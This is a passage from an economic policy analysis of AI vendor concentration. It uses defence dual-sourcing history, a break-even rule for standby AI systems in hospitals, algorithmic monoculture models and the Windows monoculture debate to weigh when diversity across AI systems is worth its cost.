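A second supplier may force the first to lower its prices or improve its product. Defence ministries have tried for decades to get this benefit by paying a second supplier to make the same weapon or component. For example, the United States funded an alternative engine for the F-35 fighter, from General Electric and Rolls-Royce, alongside Pratt & Whitney's original.

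*Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan, 2007), GAO testimony to Congress, put the remaining lifetime cost of the original engine at $53.4 billion. The second engine would add $4.5 billion if the two makers split the orders evenly, or $3.6 billion if one of them got 70%. Both figures include $1.4 billion for development. Most of the rest came from higher prices per engine, because a maker that builds fewer engines is slower to learn how to build them cheaply. An uneven split therefore preserves more of the economies of scale, which is one reason to give a standby AI system only a small share of the work.

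To repay the investment, competition had to cut costs by 12.3% with an even split and 10.3% with an uneven one. Sullivan thought this was realistic, based on experience with the F-16 fighter. In the first four years after the Air Force made General Electric and Pratt & Whitney compete for that aircraft's engines, lifetime costs came out about 21% below the original estimate. But that estimate may have been too high. Pratt & Whitney had also been criticised for its rising costs as a sole supplier, so the potential savings may have been unusually large.

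The Defense Department argued that the costs of the F-35's second engine were "significant and immediate, while the benefits are speculative", in a reply printed in GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011). The department's 2007 analysis had slightly favoured one engine, and its 2009 update slightly favoured two. Critics thought GAO had left out a large cost. GAO assumed that maintaining two kinds of engine would cost no more per flight hour than maintaining one, but the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Keep the Process Natural* cites studies that expected the differences between the engines to add billions to lifetime spending. The department cancelled the contract in April 2011 and the two makers gave up that December (Congressional Research Service, *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*), so nobody found out whether a second engine would have saved money.

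Missile programmes provide more evidence, but it is mixed. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) found that using two suppliers lost money in all four programmes it examined. Lyon (2000), in *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, found no savings for simple missiles. For complex ones, two suppliers gave up economies of scale but learned faster, and the average missile cost less by the seventh year. Lyon left open whether this saving covered the cost of teaching a second company to make the missile.

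Such comparisons can mislead because governments don't choose at random which programmes get a second supplier. Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, found that they added one more often after the first supplier had quality problems, and where the two suppliers were unlikely to keep prices high by tacit agreement. After correcting for this selection, the paper found that a second supplier did reduce costs. This is encouraging for AI buyers who can move work freely between suppliers, but less so for a rule that guarantees each of two suppliers a share, since a company sure of its orders has less reason to cut its price.

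A second supplier can be useful even if it is more expensive. *Second sourcing and the experience curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models a government that gets the best price from the original developer by credibly threatening to switch to a costlier alternative if the developer reports high costs. A hospital can make the same threat if it has a working second system, but not if it would need a year to certify a replacement.

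However, AI buyers already have some of the competition that the Pentagon had to create. Several companies sell leading models and compete for new customers, so a diversity requirement would save money mainly where a buyer has become locked in to one supplier. Public funders may be safer treating any savings as a bonus. In *Back to the Future*, Letts, McGinn and Beutel advise defence buyers to put resilience ahead of immediate savings when they choose a second source.

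The resilience a second supplier adds depends on whether it uses a different design. In the 1980s, the US Navy hired Pratt & Whitney to build General Electric's F404 engine from General Electric's design. The Navy got a more responsive supplier, but a flaw in the design would have affected both companies' engines. Similarly, two cloud companies that run the same open-weight model give a hospital competition on price but no protection against the model's mistakes.

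## When a second system is worth its cost

A standby system is worth buying if the losses it prevents in an average year exceed its yearly cost. The cost is fairly easy to estimate, but the prevented losses are harder to estimate because they depend on a failure that may never have happened before and on the chance that the same failure would disable the standby too.

### The break-even rule

Let *a* be the chance that the main system has a serious failure in a given year, and *L* the loss if it does. With one system, the average loss is *aL* a year. A standby can't help with the share β of failures that strike both systems. It can help with the other 1 − β, provided that the switch to it works, which happens with probability *s*. If *C* is the standby's full yearly cost, including any lost performance, it pays for itself when

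a(1 − β)sL > C

For example, a large group of hospitals with *a* = 2%, *L* = $5 billion and *s* = 0.8 would lose an average of $100 million a year with one system. The table shows how much of that loss a standby costing $20 million a year would prevent.

| Shared-failure fraction | Average loss prevented per year | After the $20 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 million | +$60 million |
| 0.3 | $56 million | +$36 million |
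| 0.6 | $32 million | +$12 million |
| 0.75 | $20 million | 0 |
| 0.9 | $8 million | −$12 million |

The break-even value of β is 1 − C/(asL), or 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. Above that, a second system is not worth its cost to the hospitals.

At β = 0.6 the standby appears worth buying, but only by a thin margin. That margin disappears if *a* is 1.25% instead of 2%, or if switching works only half the time. Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare failure that precisely, so a result this close to break-even is effectively a tie.

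A standby that is worth its cost on average still usually looks like a waste. If the risk of a serious failure is 2% a year, there is a two-in-three chance that none happens in 20 years, and by then the hospitals will have spent $400 million.

The rule also applies to two systems that check each other's answers. In that case, *s* is the chance that staff notice a disagreement and settle it correctly, and *C* includes the time they spend on false alarms.

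### Why a third system usually adds less

At β = 0.6, a standby leaves $68 million of the $100 million average loss in place: $60 million from failures that affect both systems and $8 million from failed switches. A third system exposed to the same shared causes can reduce only the $8 million. If switching to it also works 80% of the time, it prevents $6.4 million a year, a fifth of what the standby prevents. If all the systems depend on the same faulty switching software, it may prevent nothing.

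The third system is worth only a fifth as much as the standby ($16 million against $80 million), even when the systems share no failures, because the standby already removes most of the risk.

A third system that differs more from the main one can be worth far more. If it avoids half of the failures that the other two share, it prevents another $24 million in losses, bringing its total to $30.4 million. But in that case the hospitals bought the wrong standby, because the more different system would have had a β of 0.3 as the only standby and prevented $56 million in losses. Adding the more similar system to it would have prevented only $6.4 million more.

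### Losses that grow faster than the number of users

So far, all the hospitals have used the same main system. They could instead split evenly between two systems, with no standby for either half. Whether this reduces the average loss depends on how the loss grows with the number of hospitals affected.

If the loss grows as the number of hospitals to the power *g*, a failure that affects half of them costs L/2^g. Failures shared by both systems still cost *L* and happen with probability *a*β. Each system also fails alone with probability *a*(1 − β). Compared with using one system everywhere, the yearly saving is

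a(1 − β)L(1 − 2^(1 − g))

When the loss is proportional to the number of hospitals, *g* is 1 and the saving is zero. When the loss grows with the square of that number, *g* is 2 and the saving at β = 0.6 is $20 million a year. With *g* = 3, it is $30 million. Nobody has to switch systems in an emergency, so *s* doesn't appear in the formula.

With losses of this kind, two standbys that both "work 80% of the time" can differ in value. Suppose the loss grows with the square of the share of hospitals affected. A standby that fails completely in a fifth of emergencies prevents $32 million a year, as before. One that always rescues 80% of the hospitals leaves only 4% of the full loss (0.2²), so it prevents $38.4 million. A regulator should therefore care whether switching can fail for everyone at once, for instance because the standby's supplier has too little computing capacity.

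### Uncertainty about the shared-failure fraction

Not knowing β doesn't by itself weaken the case for a standby, because the expected benefit depends only on the average value of β. If β is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, the benefit is equally likely to be $56 million or $8 million. The expected benefit is then $32 million, the same as if β were known to be 0.6.

Uncertainty about β makes testing valuable. If the hospitals buy without testing, they gain $12 million a year on average after costs. If they first find out which value is right and buy only when β is 0.3, they gain $36 million half the time, or $18 million on average. They should be willing to pay up to the difference, $6 million a year, for a reliable test.

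A more serious problem arises when the worst failures are also the most widely shared. For example, half of serious failures might cost $1 billion and have a β of 0.3, while the other half cost $9 billion and have a β of 0.9. The average loss would still be $5 billion and the average β would still be 0.6, but the standby would prevent only $12.8 million in losses a year, less than it costs. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore apply it to each kind of failure separately and add up the results.

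Buyers can also get β wrong if they judge systems by vendor. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) studied AI agents working in sequence and found that replacing one model with a different one made failures significantly less connected in all six comparisons. Whether the new model came from another vendor made no consistent difference. The test used only one replacement from the same vendor and one from another, too few to base a purchasing policy on. It also covered only errors, not what happens when a vendor is lost.

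*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends remeasuring independence whenever a model is updated. It also notes that every model in a group follows a specification that none of them wrote. If a hospital's written rules for urgent cases contain a mistake, every system that follows the rules will repeat it. Choosing different models cannot reduce β below the minimum set by such mistakes.

### Keeping a rival approach alive

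A second system can also be worth funding because the sector may later want to replace the first. The main approach might stop improving, or its supplier might triple the price. Let *q* be the yearly chance of such a change and *V* the amount saved by having an alternative ready instead of starting from nothing. The benefit rises by *qV*, as long as *V* excludes losses already counted in *L*.

At β = 0.8, the hospitals' standby prevents $16 million in losses a year, less than its $20 million cost. If *q* is 5% and *V* is $200 million, the option to change adds $10 million, which makes the standby worth buying.

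However, this assumes that the rival would disappear without the hospitals' money. If there is only a 10% chance of that, the option adds $1 million and the standby again costs more than it is worth. Where several companies already sell competing models, the option exists without the hospitals paying for it. The argument is stronger for an approach that no company would otherwise support, although a small research team may be able to maintain it for much less than a full system in daily use would cost.

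Governments have paid for such options before. Europe funded its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States might withhold GPS, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), a summary of a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski.

### Other uses of the same money

The hospitals could spend their $20 million a year on something other than a second system. At β = 0.6, an alternative has to prevent more than $32 million in average losses to do better.

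| Measure | Prevents more than $32 million a year if | Little use against |
|---|---|---|
| More testing of one system | It prevents over 32% of serious failures | Outages and government orders |
| Staged updates | Faulty updates cause over 37% of the average loss | Outages, orders and slow errors |
| Manual fallback | Staff can avoid over 36% of the loss | Failures in very fast or high-volume work |
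| Limits on what the system may do | They cut the average loss by over 32% | Outages and government orders |

(The figure for staged updates assumes that 5% of users get each update first and that they notice 90% of serious faults before it goes further. The figure for manual fallback assumes that a tenth of failures also stop the staff from working.)

More testing is a better choice than a second system when most of the danger comes from faults inside the first system, especially faults the second would share. Some evidence on AI-written programs supports this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports that in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, a majority vote of three programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. A single program that failed a third as often would have done equally well, without two extra programs to maintain. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence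 in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, while one of the two reached 0.98 alone. The paper recommends finding the best single model before combining models.

Suppliers can make a weak second system look better than it is. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) paired human-written programs with those of a small open-weight model and in one case calculated an improvement factor of more than 2.9 million, although nearly all of that pair's reliability came from the human-written program. A buyer should ask how many of its current system's failures the second system would prevent, and at what cost.

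Staged updates work best when a new version introduces faults that appear quickly. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, an essay for a Cambridge risk-management prize, notes that the faulty security update of July 2024 did its damage in 78 minutes. If the supplier had first sent it to 5% of the machines, most of the others might have escaped. Staging costs little, but it delays urgent security fixes, and a hospital that rents a model over the internet may have no control over when the supplier changes it.

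Manual fallback can beat a second AI system even if staff are much slower, because few causes disable both people and software. In the example, staff who can avoid 40% of the loss save $36 million a year. That is more than a standby AI saves if it can avoid 80% of the loss when it works but shares 60% of the main system's failures. Manual fallback suits work in which only a small part is urgent, such as reading scans when only a few each day can't wait. It doesn't suit card payments, which arrive far too quickly for people to check. Staff also need regular practice. Hatmi cites a study of endoscopists whose skills declined after working with AI.

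Limits are most useful when a few decisions account for most of the possible loss. A bank might let its AI approve small payments alone but require a person to approve any above $1 million. This caps the damage from a wrong decision even if every AI system on the market would have made the same one. The largest payments then take longer. If the limits would have to cover most of the system's work, they would remove most of the benefit of using AI, and a second system may be cheaper.

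A government could instead spend the money on basic security. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a pound spent on basic security for critical infrastructure currently buys more protection than a pound spent training an advanced AI model, because documented attacks exploited unpatched software and default passwords. They consider only the training of a new model, so their argument doesn't rule out renting an existing one as a standby.

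The hospitals can combine these measures, but together they save less than the sum of what each would save alone. If faulty updates cause 40% of the average loss, staging prevents about $34 million a year. If β stays at 0.6, the standby then prevents only $21 million, barely more than it costs. But two companies are unlikely to release the same faulty update on the same day, so the failures that staging prevents may be the ones the standby would have covered. In that case, the standby prevents less than $5 million. It therefore makes sense to adopt the cheap measures first and then check whether a second system is still worth buying.

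### How much is known about the inputs

Ordinary AI outages happen often enough to count. The network-testing company Ookla counted days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual number of user complaints. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that four leading AI services had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Part of the rise may reflect growth in the number of users. The count doesn't give a value for *a*, because a few hours of chatbot trouble is very different from a failure that costs a sector billions.

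Data on serious failures is much scarcer. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), which models software firms that use AI agents, resorted to asking language models about a common event that would cut yearly output by at least 5%. Governments may provide better data. The UK government said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would consider how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Those reports would help estimate β only if they recorded which other systems the same cause affected.

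Two events in 2026 show why *s* and β are hard to judge in advance. The US government held back OpenAI's newest models for 12 days, until 9 July, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026). For a few days in late June, a British buyer could get neither those models nor Fable 5, though older models were still available.

On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini all had trouble within a few hours, though Claude's Sonnet model kept working. The times in Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) show that someone who switched from Claude to ChatGPT when Claude slowed down would have had about 80 minutes before ChatGPT became unstable too. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) reports that none of the companies gave a clear cause, and suggests that users switching services may have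 overloaded some of them. If so, a standby that works for one hospital could fail when every hospital switches to it.

Estimates of *L* mostly come from failures of other technology. Hatmi cites a figure of $5.4 billion for what the July 2024 update cost Fortune 500 companies. Lloyd's *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy* (2018) estimated that losing a leading cloud provider for at least three days would cost US businesses $15 billion. Insurance Day's *UK cloud service outage event loss could reach £1.7bn* reports an estimate from the Cyber Monitoring Centre. Estimates can be very uncertain even after an event. Insurance Post's *CyberCube expects AWS outage to have ‘moderate’ insurance impact* puts the insured losses from one Amazon outage within a 15-fold range, from $38 million to $581 million.

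Direct evidence on losing access to AI is old and mixed. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that when Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian software developers' output, and less experienced developers did better. But their study covered only a short period, and *Beyond Code* examined the same ban and found that access to ChatGPT raised developers' productivity. Developers in 2023 also relied on AI far less than they do now.

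According to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the UK Cabinet Office had told the business department to assess what losing access to frontier models would cost the country. The review was expected to finish within weeks, but the government doesn't appear to have published it. Its economic part reportedly covers what British firms would lose by going without a *new* model for a few weeks while foreign competitors used it. Losing a model that hospitals or banks already depend on could cause much larger losses.

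An official forecast of AI's benefits allows a rough guess at the cost of an outage. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer from October, the minister Kanishka Narayan said that AI adoption could add £55 billion to £140 billion to the UK economy in 2030, with a central estimate of £120 billion, and called the figures "hugely uncertain". At £120 billion a year, losing every AI system for 19 days would cost about £6 billion. Losing one supplier's models should cost far less, since users could switch to other suppliers or postpone some work. But an organisation that has dismantled its old way of working could lose more than AI had added.

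### Hatmi's simulation of spreading vendors

Hatmi's essay estimates what an organisation would gain by spreading its work across different AI models. It simulates 200 employees who use AI to make decisions. In 8% of quarters, or about one every three years, an outside shock coincides with the AI becoming unreliable on more of the work. Conditions are normal in the rest. Employees often follow the AI even when it is wrong, so their errors coincide. Hatmi models these coinciding errors with a formula that bank regulators use for loans that default together.

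Compared with using no AI, unmanaged AI use cuts average errors by 38% but raises worst-case quarterly losses by 56%. Spreading the work across models lowers the simulation's measure of concentration from 0.90 to 0.30 and cuts worst-case exposure by about 15% (the essay gives 13.5% elsewhere). This requires giving the models different jobs, such as daily operations and quality review, rather than hiring several vendors to supply the same central process.

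The essay also describes the 15% as a cut in the "tail risk premium", which seems to mean the extra exposure that AI adds. The essay puts this premium at 94% after adjusting for risk, so cutting it by 15% would reduce total exposure by only about 7%. Even a 15% cut in total exposure wouldn't justify the hospitals' standby. If a $5 billion loss has a 2% chance of happening each year, cutting it by 15% is worth $15 million a year, and the standby costs $20 million.

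Human judgement did better in the simulation. Requiring employees to record their own view before seeing the AI's reduced exposure by 36%, but also reduced output by 12%. Warning flags that employees could ignore reduced exposure by 19.2%. Recording their own view first helps less when employees are worse than the AI even at the tasks it handles badly, because they may replace its poor answer with a worse one.

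The 15% figure depends heavily on the assumption that spreading the work lowers concentration to 0.30. Hatmi didn't measure this, and the evidence that rival companies' models share many errors suggests the real reduction could be much smaller. The 8% crisis rate comes from large IT projects that failed catastrophically, which may be a poor guide to how often AI fails. Hatmi calls the simulation a stress test, not a forecast.

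## Why firms choose the same system when society might prefer variety

When a firm decides whether to buy a second AI system, it counts only its own losses from a failure. Those losses may be enough to make it buy one without a government requirement, but they may not be if other people bear much of the cost. In one version of the hospital example, a serious failure cost $5 billion, and a standby costing $20 million a year prevented an average of $32 million in losses a year. If the hospitals bear only $2 billion of the cost of a failure and patients and insurers bear the rest, the standby saves the hospitals only $12.8 million a year, so they won't buy it.

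One firm's choice of system can also make other firms' decisions worse, even when nothing breaks.

### A better algorithm that makes hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Neither firm can see how good the candidates are, so each ranks them using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two evaluators make independent mistakes. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

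Suppose three candidates are worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If that factor is 2 for the evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 59%. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

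| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | $62,075 | $61,525 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $63,605 | $61,652 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and get $61,652 each, less than the $62,075 each would get if both used their own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

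The harm comes from the second hire. A firm that hires first gets $73,303 on average with the algorithm and $71,429 with its own evaluator. If the first firm used the algorithm and overlooked the best candidate, a second firm using the same ranking may overlook that person too. The second firm gets $50,000 on average with the algorithm, but would get about $51,600 with its own evaluator, who sometimes catches the mistake.

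The best outcome in this example is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its own evaluator. Their two hires are then worth about $125,100 together, compared with $124,100 if both firms use evaluators and $123,300 if both use the algorithm. That arrangement doesn't last, because the firm with the evaluator can gain $127 by switching to the algorithm, even though the switch costs its rival $1,953.

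Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under the Mallows model, whatever the candidates are worth and however accurate the evaluators are, two firms can adopt the same algorithm even though society would be better off if they used separate evaluators. If the algorithm were only as accurate as an evaluator, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would prefer its own evaluator, because its ranking would then be independent of the rival's. As the algorithm improves, the firm becomes indifferent between the two, and just beyond that point both firms adopt the algorithm. Each gains almost nothing from its own switch but loses from its rival's, because a rival with a less accurate ranking would have left better candidates behind.

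This range can be narrow. In the example, both firms adopt the algorithm to their joint loss only if it puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, one firm keeps its evaluator, and above it, both firms do better with the shared algorithm than with two evaluators.

The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are also small. In one case with three candidates, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under a different standard ranking model, sharing a ranking does no harm, and in one case with 15 candidates the second firm does better by using its rival's ranking. Firms in their model can choose too little variety in ordinary conditions, but these results give little reason to expect large losses from this alone.

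### How much firms' own choices can cost

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that when no firm wants to change its choice, the people hired are worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. The result holds for any number of firms and any number of shared or private rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 model.)

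The proof considers the people whom firms would hire under the best arrangement. If at least half of their total value lies in people whom other firms would already have taken, the firms' own choices capture that half. Otherwise, at least half lies in people who are still available, and firms could get that much by switching to the rankings they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms' own choices must already yield at least half the value of the best arrangement.

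A loss of half is the worst case under the guarantee, but it would be terrible in a hospital. The guarantee also holds only if every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings are systematically biased, the loss can be far larger, and biases shared across many systems are a main reason to worry about AI in critical uses.

Raghavan now thinks critics have overstated the harm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that separate evaluators also share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates, so variety brings less independence than the models assume. A firm can also profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals' shared algorithm overlooks. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) adds that results can improve greatly when firms use a shared ranking strategically instead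 of just following it.

Markets can correct this sameness only if somebody notices that being different is profitable. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which people's choices became more varied when the payoffs rewarded variety, while language models' choices stayed as similar as before. If firms let AI agents make such decisions, the market may correct itself less than it does with human managers.

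Hedden and Raghavan also suggest combining many firms' scores into a single ranking that everyone uses. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, the combined ranking worked best, separate rankings were a close second, and an ordinary shared ranking did worst. They aren't sure it is practical, since someone would have to collect all the information that firms now gather separately. It would also put every firm on one service, so an outage would stop them all.

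Some researchers think the most compelling objection to a sector using one system is that it may stop learning about the alternatives. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each picking whichever had done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start and everyone sees the same results, everyone may abandon it for good. When the researchers divided people into separate groups that saw only their own results, people were less likely to miss the better option. In the same way, if every hospital drops the better AI system after one bad month, none of them will find out that it was better.

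### Why applicants may gain from a shared algorithm

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies a market with many firms, in which applicants also choose between offers. Each firm's estimate of an applicant is their true value plus a random error. This error is the same at every firm if they share an algorithm, and independent across firms if they use different ones.

Variety benefits firms much more when there are many of them than when there are only two. An applicant gets a job if their highest score at any firm is above the hiring threshold. With enough firms, the highest scores separate strong applicants from weak ones almost perfectly, so nearly all the jobs go to the best applicants even if each firm judges badly. This holds only if very large errors are rare. Hedden and Raghavan note that later work by Peng and Garg found the reverse when such errors are common,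 with hiring under variety becoming no better than random.

Applicants are better off on average with the shared algorithm. Anyone who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. When firms use different algorithms, many people end up at a firm they like less. Variety also gives a bigger advantage to people who send many applications. In US college admissions, students who applied to 15 or more colleges were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

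The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people are left without one whether firms share an algorithm or use different ones. Sharing an algorithm only changes who they are, and it leaves out more of the strong applicants. So although unusually many people in the pymetrics data were rejected for every position they tried, the data don't show that fewer people found work. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when outcomes depend on a single ranking.

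This reassurance applies to jobs and college places, where one applicant's rejection opens a place for another, but not to most critical uses of AI. If every hospital's system misses the same kind of tumour, no other patient benefits from the missed diagnoses.

### Reasons to fail together

Some firms choose the same system because others already use it. Besides economies of scale, a popular system has network effects, meaning it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) gave the example of Microsoft Office, which people kept using even when they wanted to switch because they had to exchange documents with everyone else. Hospitals that use the same AI system can likewise share tested instructions and hire staff who already know it.

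Managers may also feel safer if their firm fails at the same time as its rivals. Suppose a bank loses $30 million of business to its rivals whenever its AI system fails and theirs don't. It should gain about as much when only a rival's system fails, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out over time. But if the board would fire a manager for a failure that rivals avoided, and wouldn't reward the manager when a rival fails, the manager will prefer the system the rivals use.

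Banks that expect a public rescue have a reason to copy their rivals. Suppose two banks each use an AI system that fails in a given year with probability 0.1, and a failure costs the bank $100 million. The government covers 80% of each bank's cost if they fail together, because it can't let payments stop, but nothing if only one fails. With independent systems, a bank fails alone with probability 0.09 and together with its rival with probability 0.01, so its expected loss is 0.09 × $100 million + 0.01 × $20 million = $9.2 million. If both banks use the same system, they fail together, and each bank's expected loss is 0.1 × $20 million = $2 million.

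The bank fails just as often as before but expects to lose less than a quarter as much, while the government's expected bill rises from $1.6 million to $16 million. The banks don't need to coordinate for this to happen. A government promise not to rescue anyone is hard to believe when keeping it would mean a national payments failure. A charge on shared systems could correct the incentive.

This argument comes from banking, and hospitals or power companies that buy AI may reason differently. But the banking precedent is discouraging. Anabtawi and Schwarcz (2011) concluded from the global financial crisis that market participants were both unable and unwilling to protect the stability of the financial system.

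### Variety inside a firm and across a sector

Firms that diversify can still make a sector less safe if they all diversify in the same way. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows that when banks spread their risks, each becomes less likely to fail, but a crisis that hits many at once becomes more likely.

Suppose one bank lends only to farmers and another only to property developers. Each kind of lending has an 8% chance of losing $60 million in a year and a 2% chance of losing $200 million, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than $50 million, so each has a 10% chance of failing, and there is a 1% chance that both fail.

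Now the banks swap half their loans. If one kind of lending loses $60 million, each bank loses $30 million and survives. Both fail if either kind loses $200 million, or if both kinds lose $60 million. The probability that both fail is therefore (1 − 0.98²) + 0.08² = 0.046. Each bank has more than halved its own risk, but the chance that both fail has risen from 1% to 4.6%. The swap removes an 18% chance of a single failure and adds a 3.6% chance of a double one, so society is worse off if losing both banks is more than five times as bad as losing one.

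Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) explain in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* that the mix of risks that is safest for each bank isn't the one that best protects the banking system. A regulator may therefore want banks to diversify differently from one another.

For AI, the result also depends on how each firm combines its systems. Suppose two firms can choose between two independent systems, A and B, that each fail with probability 0.1.

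| Arrangement | Chance that a given firm fails | Chance that both firms fail |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms use A | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One uses A, the other uses B | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Both blend A and B, and either fault breaks the result | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Both use A and keep B as a working backup | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If both firms combine the two systems so that a fault in either one breaks the result, each firm fails with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, almost twice the 0.1 probability with one system. The two firms also now always fail together. A rule that required every firm to use two systems, without specifying how to combine them, would allow this.

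Keeping B as a backup protects each firm as well as the sector. Splitting the firms between A and B, with one system each, gives the sector the same protection against a joint failure without anyone paying for a second system, but each firm still fails 10% of the time.

The table assumes that switching always works. Suppose instead that it fails 20% of the time, and fails for both firms at once because B's supplier runs out of computing capacity. If both firms use A with B as their backup, they fail together with probability 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.028. They can bring this back to 0.01 if one firm uses A with B as its backup and the other uses B with A as its backup. When A alone fails, only the first firm has to switch, and the second keeps working even if that switch fails. This arrangement costs little more than giving both firms the same main system, but neither firm has a reason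 to set it up, because each firm's own probability of failure is still 0.028.

### The dispute over Microsoft Windows

Geer and six other computer security specialists took up much the same question in a 2003 report for a trade association that had long criticised Microsoft. Windows accounted for 94% of the operating systems sold to US consumers in 2002, so a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) could exploit the same flaws on almost any machine it reached. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government, and that Microsoft should publish the technical details competitors needed to make compatible products.

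Geer lost his job at the security company @Stake, which did business with Microsoft. Both companies denied that Microsoft was involved, according to eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*.

Critics replied that variety multiplies the weaknesses an organisation has to defend. The analyst Michael Gartenberg argued in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that a business with several operating systems takes on the security problems of all of them. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) questioned whether staff could secure eight kinds of web server and five kinds of database better than one of each. Cowan (2003), in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, had already warned that variety works better against random faults than against an intelligent attacker, who can defeat two different systems with about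 twice the effort needed for one. Defending two systems also takes about twice the effort.

Both sides were right about different kinds of harm. A second system makes data theft easier, as in the 0.19 row of the table. Spreading companies across two systems helps when the harm comes from every company stopping at once, as in the row where each firm uses a different one. Geer and colleagues were mainly worried about companies all stopping at once, and most of their critics wrote about the costs to a single company.

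In *Monoculture* (2003), an exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith observed that airlines standardise their aircraft to save on purchasing and maintenance, even though a design defect could then ground a whole fleet. This is a good argument against making every firm use several systems, but not against variety between firms. Different airlines can standardise on different aircraft, so that a defect in one type doesn't ground them all.

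Using different systems doesn't stop a failure in one from affecting the others through a shared network. In a debate reported by eWeek, Microsoft's security chief, Scott Charney, said the Slammer worm had infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet, yet its traffic had measurably slowed the whole network. He argued that if so few machines could do that, the world would need millions of operating systems, not two. The same problem applies to different AI models that share data centres.

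Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later argued in *Software Monoculture* (December 2010) that its analysis had underestimated the cost of variety. He wrote that one system secured by experts is far safer than two run by people who know each less well. Machines with the same software also differed in their firewalls, settings and updates more than he and his co-authors had assumed. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.

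In a sector where losses grow faster than the number of users affected, splitting users between even two systems cuts the average loss, as in the hospital example. Schneier's view that "two is little better than one", which he based on crops getting their resilience from hundreds of varieties, goes too far for such a sector.

In March 2006 Microsoft announced a cheaper way to create variety, in which Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code so that an attack that worked on one computer might fail on the next, and Geer claimed "total vindication", according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) concluded that a single system with this kind of automatic variation is a sensible defence. It keeps the economies of scale and requires no effort from users.

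Scrambling each copy of a program would help less with AI. It protects against attackers who need to know how the program is arranged, but it doesn't remove the program's mistakes, and every copy still stops working if the supplier withdraws the program.

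## How to price the risk of simultaneous failure

When a firm adopts the same AI system as its rivals, the average loss in its sector may not change, but losses in the worst years can become much larger. A charge based only on average losses gives the firm no reason to choose a different system.

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs $10 million. Their expected total loss is $10 million a year whether they fail independently or all together. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically falls from its average, is about $10 million if the failures are independent and $99.5 million if the firms all fail together. In the second case, the firms have a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion between them and otherwise lose nothing.

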